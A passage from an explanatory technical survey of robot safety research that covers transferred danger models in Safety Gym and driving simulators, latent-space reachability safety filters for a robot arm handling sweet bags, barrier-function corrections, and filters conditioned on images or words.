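A stricter limit on cost can have the same effect. A simulated hand trained with CPO to turn a pen without dropping it did not move at all when the limit was lowered to 0.01. Resetting the network during training, a known remedy for overfitting to early experience, led to many more failures in the island world and hardly improved performance.

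With the learned steps-to-cost model, CPO's average return in the pen task rose from 4,154 to 7,176, and the number of drops during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797. In PointGoal1, a navigation task, the return rose from 6.25 to 11.63, while the cost per step fell by about 7%. These runs started with an untrained representation, so they don't test transfer.

### From pressing buttons to reaching a goal

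For the transfer test, the researchers trained the steps-to-cost model on PointButton1 and moved it to PointGoal1, both tasks from OpenAI's Safety Gym. In PointButton1, a small robot must press the correct button while avoiding wrong buttons, hazard zones and moving objects. In PointGoal1, it must reach a goal position while avoiding hazard zones. In some runs the robot kept its policy from the button task, and in others it started with a new one. The steps-to-cost model either stayed frozen or kept learning. Mani and colleagues report the results in learning curves and text, without a table of final scores.

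| Policy at the start | Steps-to-cost model | Compared with | Outcome in PointGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Transferred, frozen | New policy without the model | Learned faster and met the cost limit sooner |
| New | Transferred, frozen | New policy with a model trained from scratch on PointGoal1 | Worse final performance |
| New | Transferred, fine-tuned | New policy with a model trained from scratch on PointGoal1 | Similar final performance, met the cost limit sooner |
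| Transferred | None | New policy without the model | Learned faster |
| Transferred | Transferred, frozen | Transferred policy without the model | Learned much faster |
| Transferred | Transferred, fine-tuned | Transferred policy with the frozen model | Learned faster still and kept to the cost limit better |

The first row is the clearest evidence that learned danger can carry over by itself, since the policy was new and only the model came from the button task. In the second row, leaving the model unchanged led to a worse final result, which Mani and colleagues attribute to the different distribution of costly states in the two tasks. They also transferred both the policy and a frozen model trained with a cost limit of 10 to PointGoal1 with other limits. The robot again learned faster than one with a transferred policy alone. This is expected, because changing the limit does not change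 the distances to the hazards.

A pre-trained critic for task value lost its early advantage more completely. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares a critic pre-trained on 64 robot tasks with one trained from scratch, on unseen scenes and on unseen objects. The pre-trained critic began with a much higher success rate, but its lead was gone after one more round of training, and it then fell behind in both tests. The paper suggests that the pre-trained network may have lost some of its ability to learn, but does not establish the cause. Mani's fine-tuned safety model did at least match one trained from scratch, though on a single pair of tasks.

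The two tasks have the same robot body, the same two controls (one for driving and one for turning) and the same hazard zones. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the zones in PointGoal1 as places where the robot incurs a cost of 1 as long as it stays inside. The sensors matched only after Mani and colleagues changed them. Safety Gym normally supplies a separate set of simulated laser distance readings (lidar) for each type of object, so the two tasks have different numbers of inputs. The researchers merged these sets into one, which reports the distance to the nearest object in each direction and the type of that object. Because the input included the object's type, the model didn't have to recognise a hazard in an unfamiliar form.

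Transferring from the button task to the goal task was also easier than the reverse would have been. The button task contains hazard zones, wrong buttons and moving objects, so the model had already been trained on hazard zones, the only kind of hazard in the goal task. In the other direction, wrong buttons and moving objects would both have been new. Wrong buttons are especially difficult because the same button can be the right one at another moment, so the failure set depends on the current goal.

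Of the five kinds of change in the first section, the experiment therefore covers a new goal and, in some cases, a new policy. It also removes some hazards but adds none, and appearance and dynamics stay the same. Mani and colleagues mention that the model can also miss danger beyond its horizon. A robot at the entrance of a long one-way track that ends in a hazard is in great danger, but the model would rate its state as safe because the violation is too many steps away.

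### The same representation in recorded traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, independently tested the method in a driving simulator that recreates recorded traffic scenes from two datasets, Waymo's Open Motion Dataset and NuPlan. Each collision or departure from the road incurred a cost of 2. They trained five constrained learning algorithms on one dataset, each with and without the steps-to-cost model, and then tested them on 1,000 scenes from the other without further training. In each table cell, the first number is the result without the model and the second is the result with it. Success is the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination.

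| Algorithm | NuPlan to Waymo: cost | NuPlan to Waymo: success | Waymo to NuPlan: cost | Waymo to NuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.12 / 2.63 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 2.13 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.83 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.49 / 1.45 | 0.75 / 0.60 | 2.85 / 1.61 | 0.65 / 0.49 |
| TRPO-PID | 2.95 / 5.43 | 0.42 / 0.69 | 9.70 / 3.25 | 0.56 / 0.65 |
| OnCRPO | 7.61 / 3.81 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 2.50 / 4.56 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
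| P3O | 2.22 / 2.68 | 0.74 / 0.92 | 3.23 / 1.79 | 0.75 / 0.56 |

Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that the representation improves generalisation in several cases, with benefits that vary by algorithm. The table supports the claim that benefits vary better than the claim that generalisation improves. Cost fell in six of the ten comparisons and success rose in five, but both improved in only two, CPO and TRPO-PID when transferred from Waymo to NuPlan. The researchers recommend PPO-Lagrangian with the model where low cost matters most, since its cost fell in both directions. But its cars also covered far less of the route, 37% instead of 73% in one direction and 52% instead of 74% in the other. Part of the drop in cost may come from driving less, which is the over-caution that the representation was supposed to correct.

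CPO, the algorithm in Mani's transfer test, showed a similar problem even when the dataset stayed the same. With the model, its success rate fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on Waymo scenes and from 0.79 to 0.78 on NuPlan scenes, while its cost also fell. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suspect that CPO's constraints and the danger predictions together make the policy too conservative in complex traffic.

Unlike Mani's, this experiment transferred the policy and the model together, without further training, so it can't show how much a transferred danger model would help a new policy. It does suggest that varied training data matter. The Waymo scenes contained 85 vehicles on average and the NuPlan scenes 52, and cars trained on Waymo generally coped better with NuPlan than cars trained on NuPlan did with Waymo.

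The benefit was clearest with random noise added to the simulated lidar. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to over 10 at fairly low noise levels, but stayed below 3 with the steps-to-cost model. The model's predictions apparently steadied the policy's actions, even though the predictions came from the same noisy readings. Random noise is a milder disturbance than rain or fog, which the researchers leave for later tests.

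### Carrying over a policy instead

Safe transfer reinforcement learning, the wider field these methods belong to, also includes ways to reuse a cautious policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, first train a "teacher" policy in a simple highway simulation that rewards it only for moving. A "student" policy then learns to change lanes in denser traffic. If the cost at the previous step exceeds a threshold, the teacher takes over for the rest of the episode. The threshold rises as the student improves, so the teacher takes over less often. The cost rises as soon as the time gap to a neighbouring car falls below 1.2 seconds, so the teacher can take over before a collision, but this relies on a hand-written warning rule.

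At three traffic densities, the trained student had an average cost of 0.09 to 0.16 and crashed in 1% to 2% of test episodes. When the source policy was instead trained further on the new task, its average cost was 0.68 to 0.99 and it crashed in 2% to 5% of episodes. At medium density, the teacher alone crashed in only 1% of episodes, but it earned about a third less reward than the trained student. In a test with replayed traffic from a real highway, the student's crash rate was only slightly lower, at 9% against 10%, and its average cost was 0.73 against 1.01.

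*SafeAdapt* (2026) addresses the opposite risk, that a policy becomes unsafe on its old task while adapting to a new one. The method looks for a region of network parameters in which every policy is provably safe on the old task, and keeps the adapted policy inside it. The guarantee doesn't extend to the new task.

There may be a general reason why safe policies are hard to transfer to new tasks. Slutzky and Slor (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained networks to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher in simulated quadcopter navigation. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but on unseen tasks the networks had considerably more trouble imitating the safe one. For a standard class of linear control problems, the paper proves that in many cases a small change in the task can change the best controller more when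 that controller must also withstand disturbances. This is a further reason to keep the estimate of danger separate from the policy. The new policy must still reach its goal using only the actions that the estimate allows, which can reduce performance, as the cube experiment of Srinivasan and colleagues shows.

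## A filter that stops a robot arm from spilling

A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets receives only camera images and the position of its gripper. There is no practical equation for how the sweets move in the crumpling bag, but anyone can tell from a photograph whether some have fallen onto the table. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used such judgements to learn a safety value by applying Hamilton-Jacobi reachability in the latent space of a world model. Their latent safety filter leaves the task policy unchanged and overrides only actions predicted to lead to a spill.

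### From labelled images to a margin function

The researchers first trained a world model on recordings of the robot, including successful runs, random movements and unsafe demonstrations. A model can hardly predict a spill if its training data contains none. In simulation, they used a recurrent state-space model. Its latent state includes a running memory of earlier images and actions, so it can represent things that a single image doesn't show, such as the direction of movement. For the real arm, they used DINO-WM, which predicts the features that DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision network, would extract from the next camera images.

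A person then labels recorded images as failed or not failed, judging only whether harm has already happened. An image taken just before an unavoidable spill is therefore labelled not failed. The labels identify only the failure set, so the algorithm has to compute the larger unsafe set.

The third step is to fit the margin function ℓ, a small network that takes a latent z and should output a positive number for safe images and a negative one for failed images. Training minimises a hinge loss:

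L = average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failed images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

For example, with δ = 0.75, a safe image with a margin of 0.2 adds 0.55 to the loss, and one with a margin of 0.9 adds nothing. A failed image with a margin of 0.2 adds 0.95, and it adds nothing only when its margin is −0.75 or lower. If δ were zero, the network could output zero for every image and have no loss. The hyperbolic tangent then maps the margin into the range from −1 to 1.

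This loss doesn't require the margin to shrink as a spill approaches. An image of a bag lying flat on the table and one of a bag about to tip over can both have a margin of 0.9. This is harmless for the method as first published, but it caused problems when researchers later tried to make the filter's corrections smoother.

### Learning the safety value in imagination

The margin function detects present harm, like the bumper switch on the cart in the first section. To look ahead, the researchers solved the discounted safety Bellman equation:

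V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of E[V(z′)] }

Here z′ is the next latent after an action, E is an average over the world model's predictions, and γ is the discount factor. The term in braces is the worse of the present margin and the value of the best available continuation. The equation goes back to *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019).

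Without the discount, the equation would be V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max E[V(z′)]}, which matches the definition of the safety value more closely but is hard to learn from. If a bag rests on the table with a margin of 0.4 and can stay there for ever, the undiscounted equation becomes V = min(0.4, V). The correct answer, 0.4, satisfies it, but so does every lower number, including −3. With γ = 0.9, the only solution is 0.4. The discount also makes the equation a contraction, so each round of exact updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe γ as the probability that the episode continues.

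The algorithm learns this value without moving the robot. It encodes a recorded image, uses the world model to predict the results of a series of actions, and trains on the predicted latents and their margins. A critic network estimates the safety value Q(z, a) that follows an action. An actor network learns to choose the action with the highest estimate and becomes the backup policy. Nobody has to demonstrate how to rescue a tilting bag. Real spills are needed only for the recordings, because all spills in this phase are predicted by the world model.

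While the robot is running, the filter encodes the current camera images and predicts the safety value of the action the task policy proposes. If the value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action unchanged. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over for that step. In theory the threshold should be zero, but the researchers set it at 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm, which leaves room for errors in the learned value.

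### How a discount can hide a spill

Suppose that in state B the arm has tilted the bag so far that sweets will fall out at the next step, whatever the arm does. Nothing has fallen yet, so B has a margin of 0.4. The only state that can follow is C, in which sweets are on the table and will stay there. Its margin and its value are both −0.5. With γ = 0.9, the value of B is

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.04 − 0.45 = −0.41

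and a filter with a threshold of zero would refuse any action that leads to B. With γ = 0.4, the value is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.24 − 0.20 = +0.04

and the same filter would allow the action, although a spill is certain. The sign changes at a γ of about 0.44. A threshold of 0.3 would catch B in both cases, but it would also refuse actions leading to a state with a margin of 0.2 from which nothing bad ever happens.

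Earlier warnings require a γ closer to 1. If a chain of states, each with a margin of 0.4, leads to C, the value k steps before the spill is 0.4 − 0.9 · γᵏ. At γ = 0.9 this is positive eight or more steps before the spill, so a filter with a threshold of zero would classify a bag that is certain to spill in eight steps as safe. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used γ = 0.9999, which would keep the value negative for roughly 8,100 steps before the spill, but each round of updates is then guaranteed to remove only a ten-thousandth of the largest error.

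Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same dilemma for a related formula that gives less weight to late failures. The safe set it produces can be too large or too small. The set becomes exact only when the discount vanishes, but then convergence is no longer guaranteed.

One solution is to discount each future margin as a whole instead of blending it with the present one. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a value can be learned by a contraction and still has the right sign. In the example, B would get γ × (−0.5), which is −0.45 at γ = 0.9 and −0.20 at γ = 0.4. Multiplying by a positive number never turns a negative margin positive. However, over an unlimited horizon,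 the same multiplication reduces the value of every safe state to zero, because even a large margin is multiplied by almost zero if it is far enough in the future. A filter that depends on how safe a state is, such as one with a threshold of 0.3, would lose that information.

Chen and colleagues keep the margins undiscounted and change the training targets. For each recorded state, they draw a random number of steps and take the worst margin observed over those steps. They include the network's own estimate for the final state only with a probability that falls as the number of steps grows. With their main setting, the targets cover 100 steps on average. On simulated and real humanoid robots that had to keep their balance and avoid obstacles, this method located the boundary of the safe set better than the one-step equation did. But the value function is learned for one fixed walking policy,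 so it would have to be learned again for a different one.

### Checking the method on a car and on blocks

Nobody knows the true unsafe set for a bag of sweets, so the researchers first tested the method on a problem with an exact solution. A simulated Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and can only steer, had to avoid a round obstacle. Unlike the cart, it can't brake, so its unsafe set contains the states from which even the sharpest turn comes too late. If the car moves at 1 unit per second, turns by at most 2 radians per second and heads straight for the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 0.5, it must start turning at least 0.37 units before the obstacle's edge.

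The researchers trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random driving and learned the safety value from images. They compared its sign with that of the exact solution, computed on a grid. The F1 score was 0.984 in the paper and 0.982 on the project page. The same kind of learning with access to the car's true state reached 0.987. Working from images therefore lowered the score only slightly in this test, and most of the remaining error presumably came from the learning algorithm rather than the latent representation.

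The learned method kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states, a failure rate of 4%. As these failures illustrate, a small error in the boundary matters more than its share of all states suggests. Most states are far from the obstacle and easy to classify, but a car about to hit something has to pass through the boundary, where the errors tend to be.

The second simulation had no exact solution. A robot arm had to pick up a green block without knocking over the red blocks around it. Its task policy had been trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but still toppled some in 36% of runs. Adding the filter lowered the rate to 20%. The researchers also tested the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues from the previous section. In some of its runs, the arm toppled no blocks but didn't finish the task. This happened in 4% of runs with a risk threshold of 0.1 and in 70% with a threshold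 of 0.05.

A safety critic's threshold is easy to interpret because it is a probability, but this result qualifies that advantage. In this task, halving the permitted risk would have stopped the robot from finishing most of its runs. This may be partly because a critic's estimate includes the mistakes of the policy it was trained on, while the latent filter's safety value does not. But the latent filter's threshold also needs tuning, and a violation in one run out of five is far from safe. According to Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, the filter sometimes allowed an unsafe action because the world model had wrongly predicted the action's consequences. Later research tries to correct the safety value for such errors.

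### Lifting an open bag of Skittles

In the hardware test, a Franka Research 3 arm had to pick up an opened bag of Skittles. The safety requirement was that no sweets fall out. One camera was mounted on the arm's wrist, and another faced the scene from the front.

A policy that had learned the task by imitation spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it (the paper reports 73.4% and 26.4%). If the filter made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Three of the four remaining spills involved only one Skittle each, so if the severity of harm matters, the improvement is larger than the count of failed runs suggests. One lost sweet and an emptied bag get the same label, so the filter was not trained to favor smaller spills.

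The researchers attribute many of the remaining failures to what the cameras can't see. The images don't show where the sweets are inside the bag, so the filter occasionally lets one or two slip out. A more serious spill occurred when neither camera could see the open end. More training on the same views would not fully solve this, because two bags whose contents are distributed differently can produce the same latent. A later section covers hazards invisible to the camera.

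### Which changes the filter survived

The experiments on the arm covered three of the five kinds of change from the first section.

The clearest success was with new policies. The same filter worked with a person steering the arm by remote control, with the imitation policy that often spilled, and with a second learned policy that already did the task well. It didn't reduce the success of this stronger policy, which matters because people would soon switch off a filter that hampers a good policy. In theory the safety value doesn't depend on the task policy, and that held here. But all three lifted the same kind of bag, so they probably visited states similar to those in the recordings.

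To test whether the filter could handle a change in appearance, the researchers used Skittles bags of other colours and a different background, then replayed a recorded sequence of unsafe arm movements. Because the proposed movements were the same each time, any difference in the outcome would come from the filter. The filter prevented the spill without further training. The researchers suspect this is because its encoder, DINOv2, had already been trained on a huge variety of images. If so, a world model trained from scratch on one bag might lack this robustness.

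The filter failed on bags of M&M's, which have different dynamics from bags of Skittles, and sweets spilled from both the Classic and Peanut varieties. This fits how the filter works. Its margin function may still recognise sweets on a table, but its backup policy and safety value depend on predictions of how the bag will behave when the arm moves it, and the world model learned those from Skittles. The loaded cart in the first section is a similar case.

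The evidence for both results is thin. The researchers ran one replay for each condition and report no failure rates, so either result could be due to chance. The M&M's and Skittles bags also differ in both appearance and dynamics. The results with recoloured bags make dynamics the likelier cause but don't prove it. Filling a Skittles bag with M&M's could separate the two.

The goal and the hazard stayed the same throughout. The labels fix the failure set before training, so a filter trained on spills gives no protection against, say, crushing the sweets. Preventing that would take new labels, a new margin function and another round of learning in imagination, although the world model could be reused. The next section covers filters that let a user choose the hazards at run time.

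Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy state that their method doesn't ensure safety in all cases. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives a guarantee when the dynamics are known and the equation is solved exactly. The latent filter uses learned approximations of both the dynamics and the solution, so it keeps the structure of the theory but loses the guarantee. It also relies on a person being able to recognise a failure in an image, so it misses harms such as an overheated motor unless another sensor detects them.

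### Correcting actions instead of replacing them

A filter that switches to a backup policy can prevent spills by stopping the arm from completing its task. If the arm tries to lift the bag by the wrong end, the backup policy holds the bag down, the task policy tries again, and the bag never leaves the table. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore changed the last step of the method in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) so that the filter corrects an action no more than necessary.

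Control barrier functions, introduced in the first section, limit how quickly a system may approach the unsafe set. In the latent version, the learned safety value plays this role. An action a is acceptable if

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α · (V(z) − ε)

where V(z) is the value of the safest available action, ε is a small allowance for learning errors and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose V(z) is 0.65, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85. An acceptable action must then have a value of at least 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.56. At a value of 0.25, the minimum is 0.22, so the permitted loss per step shrinks from 0.09 to 0.03 as the robot gets closer to danger. A switching filter with a threshold of 0.05 would allow any loss until the threshold and then take away control completely.

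To find a correction, the filter samples actions from a mixture of the task policy and the backup policy, discards those that break the rule and picks the one closest to what the task policy proposed. If none passes, the backup policy acts. The filter can check 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds because the critic scores them directly. When the world model had to predict each action's outcome first, checking ten actions took 41 milliseconds, and the graphics card ran out of memory with more than 50 actions.

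#### Why the original value function was too abrupt

The original safety value doesn't suit this rule, because the hinge loss produces a margin function that is nearly flat inside and outside the failure set and jumps at the boundary. The value function takes on the same shape. In the car test, all sampled actions had similarly high values until shortly before a collision, so the values couldn't be used to identify the safer actions.

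Nakamura and colleagues analyse this with the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If L_ℓ and L_V are the constants of the margin and the value, and L_f measures how far one step can drive two neighbouring states apart, they prove that

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ · L_f) }

provided that γ · L_f is below 1. They conclude that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin function. Strictly, the bound shows only that a smooth margin is enough under these conditions, since an abrupt margin could still happen to produce a smooth value. The condition is also demanding. With the discount factor of 0.995 that they used on the real arm, two neighbouring states may move apart by only about 0.5% per step, which contact between a gripper and a bag could easily exceed. The researchers acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold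 in a learned latent space. The case for smoother margins therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

They smooth the margin with a technique from Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator. Training rewards a large difference between the average margins of safe and failed images, but penalises the network if its output changes too steeply or too gently along straight lines between the latents of safe and failed images. A hinge loss with δ = 0 keeps the margin's sign correct. The labels are the same as before. In the car simulation, the largest change in margin between consecutive steps fell from 1.2 to 0.17, and the F1 score for recognising failures rose from 0.981 to 0.991.

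The imagined training data cause a second problem. The original critic learned from the backup policy's actions, and a good backup policy may never grasp the bag. The critic then has to extrapolate to estimate how dangerous it is to drag or lift one. Nakamura and colleagues therefore let the task policy produce half of the imagined sequences. Each sequence lasts only eight steps because the world model's predictions become less accurate over longer ones.

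#### Results on the car and the arm

The car now had to pass two round obstacles under a policy that avoided collisions in only 41% of runs. The table shows the share of runs without a collision and how much the filters changed the steering command, on average, when they intervened.

| Margin function | Filter | Average change | Collision-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Switching | 1.5 | 97% |
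| Original | Barrier | 1.3 | 97% |
| Smoothed | Switching | 2.0 | 100% |
| Smoothed | Barrier | 1.1 | 100% |

The barrier filter's corrections were 45% smaller than the switching filter's with the smoothed margin, and 13% smaller with the original margin. The gap widened partly because the switching filter made larger corrections with the smoothed margin. The barrier filter's own average correction fell by about 15%, from 1.3 with the original margin to 1.1 with the smoothed one, and corrections varied a great deal within each group.

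The results with Skittles were more striking. The task policy had learned from demonstrations that included safe grasps by the bag's open end and unsafe grasps by its closed end. The researchers ran each filter 20 times from each of three starting positions. A run counted as stalled if nothing spilled but the arm did not lift the bag.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
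| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, smoothed margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, original margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smoothed margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switching filter, the arm stalled whenever it would have spilled, so it was safer but no more useful. The smoothed barrier filter instead steered the arm towards a safe grasp. From the position where the unfiltered policy always spilled, the barrier filter lifted the bag safely in all 20 runs, while the switching filter succeeded in 10% of runs. From the position where the policy wavered between the two grasps, the barrier filter succeeded in 40% of runs and the switching filter in 5%. In the other 60% of its runs from that position, the barrier filter prevented a spill but sometimes left the arm in situations that the task policy had not learned to handle. From the third position, where the policy always chose the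 safe grasp, no filter hindered it.

None of the filters allowed a spill in 60 runs, whereas the earlier paper's filter allowed four in 15. The new switching filter did as well as the others, so the smoother corrections can't explain the difference. The newer system used a different vision network (DINOv3), new training data and fixed starting positions, so the two spill rates aren't comparable.

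In a separate test, the researchers gave the arm a fixed diagonal lifting movement that always spilled the bag without a filter. The barrier filter blocked the upward part and let the arm slide the bag along the table. When they left the task policy's sequences out of the critic's mixed training data, the arm moved erratically and spilled the bag in two of ten trials.

This improvement makes the filter less independent of the task policy. The original filter did not depend on the policy it supervised, and one trained filter could serve a person and two different networks. The barrier version's critic learns from imagined sequences of one policy, which Nakamura and colleagues assume is available and stays fixed during training. The filter can still check actions from another policy, but if that policy handles the bag in a new way, the critic may be as unreliable as the one trained without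 mixed data. The experiments used the policy from training, so they don't show how often a new policy would require a new critic.

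## Hazards named or discovered after training

The filter for the bag of sweets had a fixed failure set because a person labelled the spills before training. Often nobody knows the hazard that early. A user may decide during operation that one corner of a table has to stay clear. AnySafe, a safety filter, addresses this case by taking a picture of the outcome to avoid as an input. Water may also leak into a corridor after a robot has set off. EnvGuard, a navigation system, addresses this kind of hazard by using sensors mounted in the building to estimate where danger is developing.

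### A picture of what must not happen

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses a robot arm that sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush. In one run, the arm must keep the chocolates out of a certain area. In the next, it must collect them in that area and keep a different area clear. The filter from *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* would need retraining for each area that must stay clear.

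AnySafe replaces the classifier for one kind of failure with a comparison of two latents. If z is the current latent and z_c the latent of the user's constraint image, the margin is

ℓ(z; z_c) = −sim( P(z), P(z_c) )

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. P, the failure projector, is a small network that keeps only the features relevant to failure. A state belongs to the failure set if its margin is at most a threshold δ. With δ = −0.7, for example, every state with a similarity of at least 0.7 counts as a failure.

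The projector is needed because two photographs of the same table look very similar even when the chocolates are in different places. Agrawal and colleagues trained it on pairs of images to reproduce a similarity score computed from the objects' positions. For the real arm, the training required 300 trajectories with labelled positions.

These labels also determine which feature of a photograph counts as the hazard. A photograph of chocolates in a corner also shows the arm's pose and the lighting, and nothing in it marks the chocolates' position as the problem. The projector learned from the labels to compare positions, so the user can choose where objects must not go. Given a photograph of a crushed chocolate, the system would presumably keep objects out of the place where the chocolate lies but would not prevent crushing.

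#### Training on every possible constraint

To learn the safety value, the algorithm draws two images at random from the world model's training data, one as the starting point and the other as the constraint. The world model then predicts up to 30 steps from the starting point, and the margin of each predicted latent is the negative of its similarity to the constraint. The safety Bellman equation from the previous section stays the same, except that the value and the backup policy also take z_c as an input. The same position of the chocolates can therefore have a low value under one constraint and a high value under another.

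The value V(z; z_c) estimates the scene's highest future similarity to the forbidden picture, with the sign reversed, when the backup policy acts to keep that similarity as low as possible. If the highest similarity is 0.75, the value is −0.75 (ignoring the discount), and with δ = −0.7 the filter rejects the action. At run time the user supplies a picture, the encoder turns it into z_c, and the filter uses z_c without further training.

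#### Calibrating the threshold

How similar a state must be to a known failure to count as one depends on the user, so Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold δ by conformal calibration. They use held-out pairs of images that a user would regard as the same failure, such as two images of a car at positions within 0.5 m of each other. With N such pairs and a permitted error rate α, δ is the k-th smallest margin, where k is (1 − α)(N + 1) rounded up. For 99 pairs and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest margin is −0.62, the failure set contains every state with a similarity of at least 0.62. A new matching pair then falls inside the set with a probability of at least 90%, provided it is exchangeable with the calibration pairs.

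That probability is an average over constraints as well as states, so the filter may recognise fewer failures for a particular picture, especially an unusual one.

The bound also covers only the similarity measure, not errors in the learned safety value to which the filter applies δ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that applying δ to the value is valid if the value is exact, because subtracting δ from every margin subtracts δ from every value. A user can therefore enlarge the failure set after training by raising the threshold.

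### What adaptability cost

The first test used a simulated car like the one in the previous section. The researchers tried 50 constraint images, each representing a round forbidden area with a radius of 0.5 m, and compared the results with an exact solution. They tested the fixed filters only on a forbidden area in the centre. The last column covers 250 starting states from which it was possible to keep the car safe, and gives the share from which the backup policy did so.

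| Filter | F1 score | False-positive rate | Kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed area, failure labels | 0.980 | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| Fixed area, similarity | 0.975 | 8.0% | 90.4% |
| AnySafe | 0.971 | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 0.933 | 48.0% | 83.6% |

The reported precision and recall imply that nearly four fifths of all states count as positive, so "positive" presumably means safe, and a false positive is an unsafe state that the filter classifies as safe. This error doubled between the first two rows, where the only change was measuring danger by similarity instead of failure labels. It hardly rose further when the filter also had to handle any constraint, so adaptability added little error in this test.

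Even with calibration for 99.5% recall of failures and a small added margin, the car still entered the forbidden area from 7.6% of the starting states. Most of this gap probably comes from the learned value and backup policy, which the calibration doesn't cover.

A safety value can become much less effective when an encoder drops information. The similarity labels for the car depend on its position and ignore its heading. When the safety value received only the projected versions of both latents, the share of starts kept safe fell from 92.4% to 50.4%. Heading strongly affects whether the car can still stay out of the forbidden area, even though it doesn't affect whether the car is there now.

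Recalibration changed the size of the forbidden area as intended. With thresholds for radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.377, 0.477 and 0.569 m. Each average is above its radius but slightly below the paper's target of the radius plus 0.1 m.

#### Sweeping chocolates

For the hardware test, Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 sweeping movements, each bringing the objects close to the area in a different constraint picture, then replayed them with the filter on. For comparison, they trained fixed filters for three areas and used the one that best matched each constraint picture. AnySafe succeeded more often than the fixed filters, and the objects came within the threshold distance of the forbidden position less than 2% of the time.

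This comparison favours AnySafe by design, since three fixed filters can't cover 30 different constraints. A second test, which replayed a movement through all three areas, was more informative about quality. AnySafe's safety values were similar to those of the specialised filter for each area. Given a picture of a position between the second and third areas, AnySafe also recognised the danger there, which none of the fixed filters did.

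This intermediate constraint was new only to the fixed filters, although the *AnySafe* project page calls it "unseen". In its limitations section, *AnySafe* states that the method assumes constraint images seen during world-model training, and leaves generalisation to other images open. The world model had learned from 1,300 recordings of the arm moving objects around the same table. Of the five kinds of change in the first section, *AnySafe* therefore handles a new hazard only in a restricted sense: the failure set can change after training, but only among situations that the robot has already recorded and only along the features that the projector compares.

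### Naming a hazard in words

A written constraint might cover more hazards, because a vision-language model already associates words with many objects that the safety filter has never encountered. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to add verbally described areas to a mobile robot's failure set, then recomputes the reachability solution while the robot is running. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) instead trains one filter in advance that takes a sentence such as "avoid the milk box" as an input. The vision-language part of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, produces the filter's latent by processing the camera images, the sentence and the arm's pose together.

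The filter reduced collisions in simulation, but task performance dropped sharply. An arm carrying a block to a goal collided with a named object in 76% of runs without the filter and 46% with it, while its success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, the collision rate fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to about 6%. Poor vision can't fully explain the remaining collisions, since the collision rate in the carrying task was also 46% when the filter received exact object positions.

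Tabbara and colleagues tested whether the filter responded to the words by placing two objects in each scene and naming one as the obstacle. They steered the arm towards the named object in one run and towards the other object, which it was allowed to touch, in a second run. A perfect filter would always allow contact with the permitted object and never allow contact with the named one.

| Task and objects | Touched permitted object | Touched named object |
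|---|---|---|
| Carrying, objects from training | 74% | 26% |
| Carrying, new objects | 60% | 52% |
| Wiping, objects from training | 56% | 38% |
| Wiping, new objects | 70% | 56% |

In the carrying task, the gap between the two columns shrank from 48 percentage points to 8 when the objects were new, so the filter barely distinguished the forbidden moka pot from the permitted book. In wiping, the gap was already small and shrank from 18 points to 14. Block stacking gave better results. The constraint named the colour of the next block to grasp. With three blocks, the arm kept to the right order in 82% of runs with new colours and 80% with the training colours. With four blocks, the rate fell from 64% with the training colours to 44% with new ones. Tabbara and colleagues call this partial transfer and acknowledge that their filter handles only the types of constraint it was trained on.

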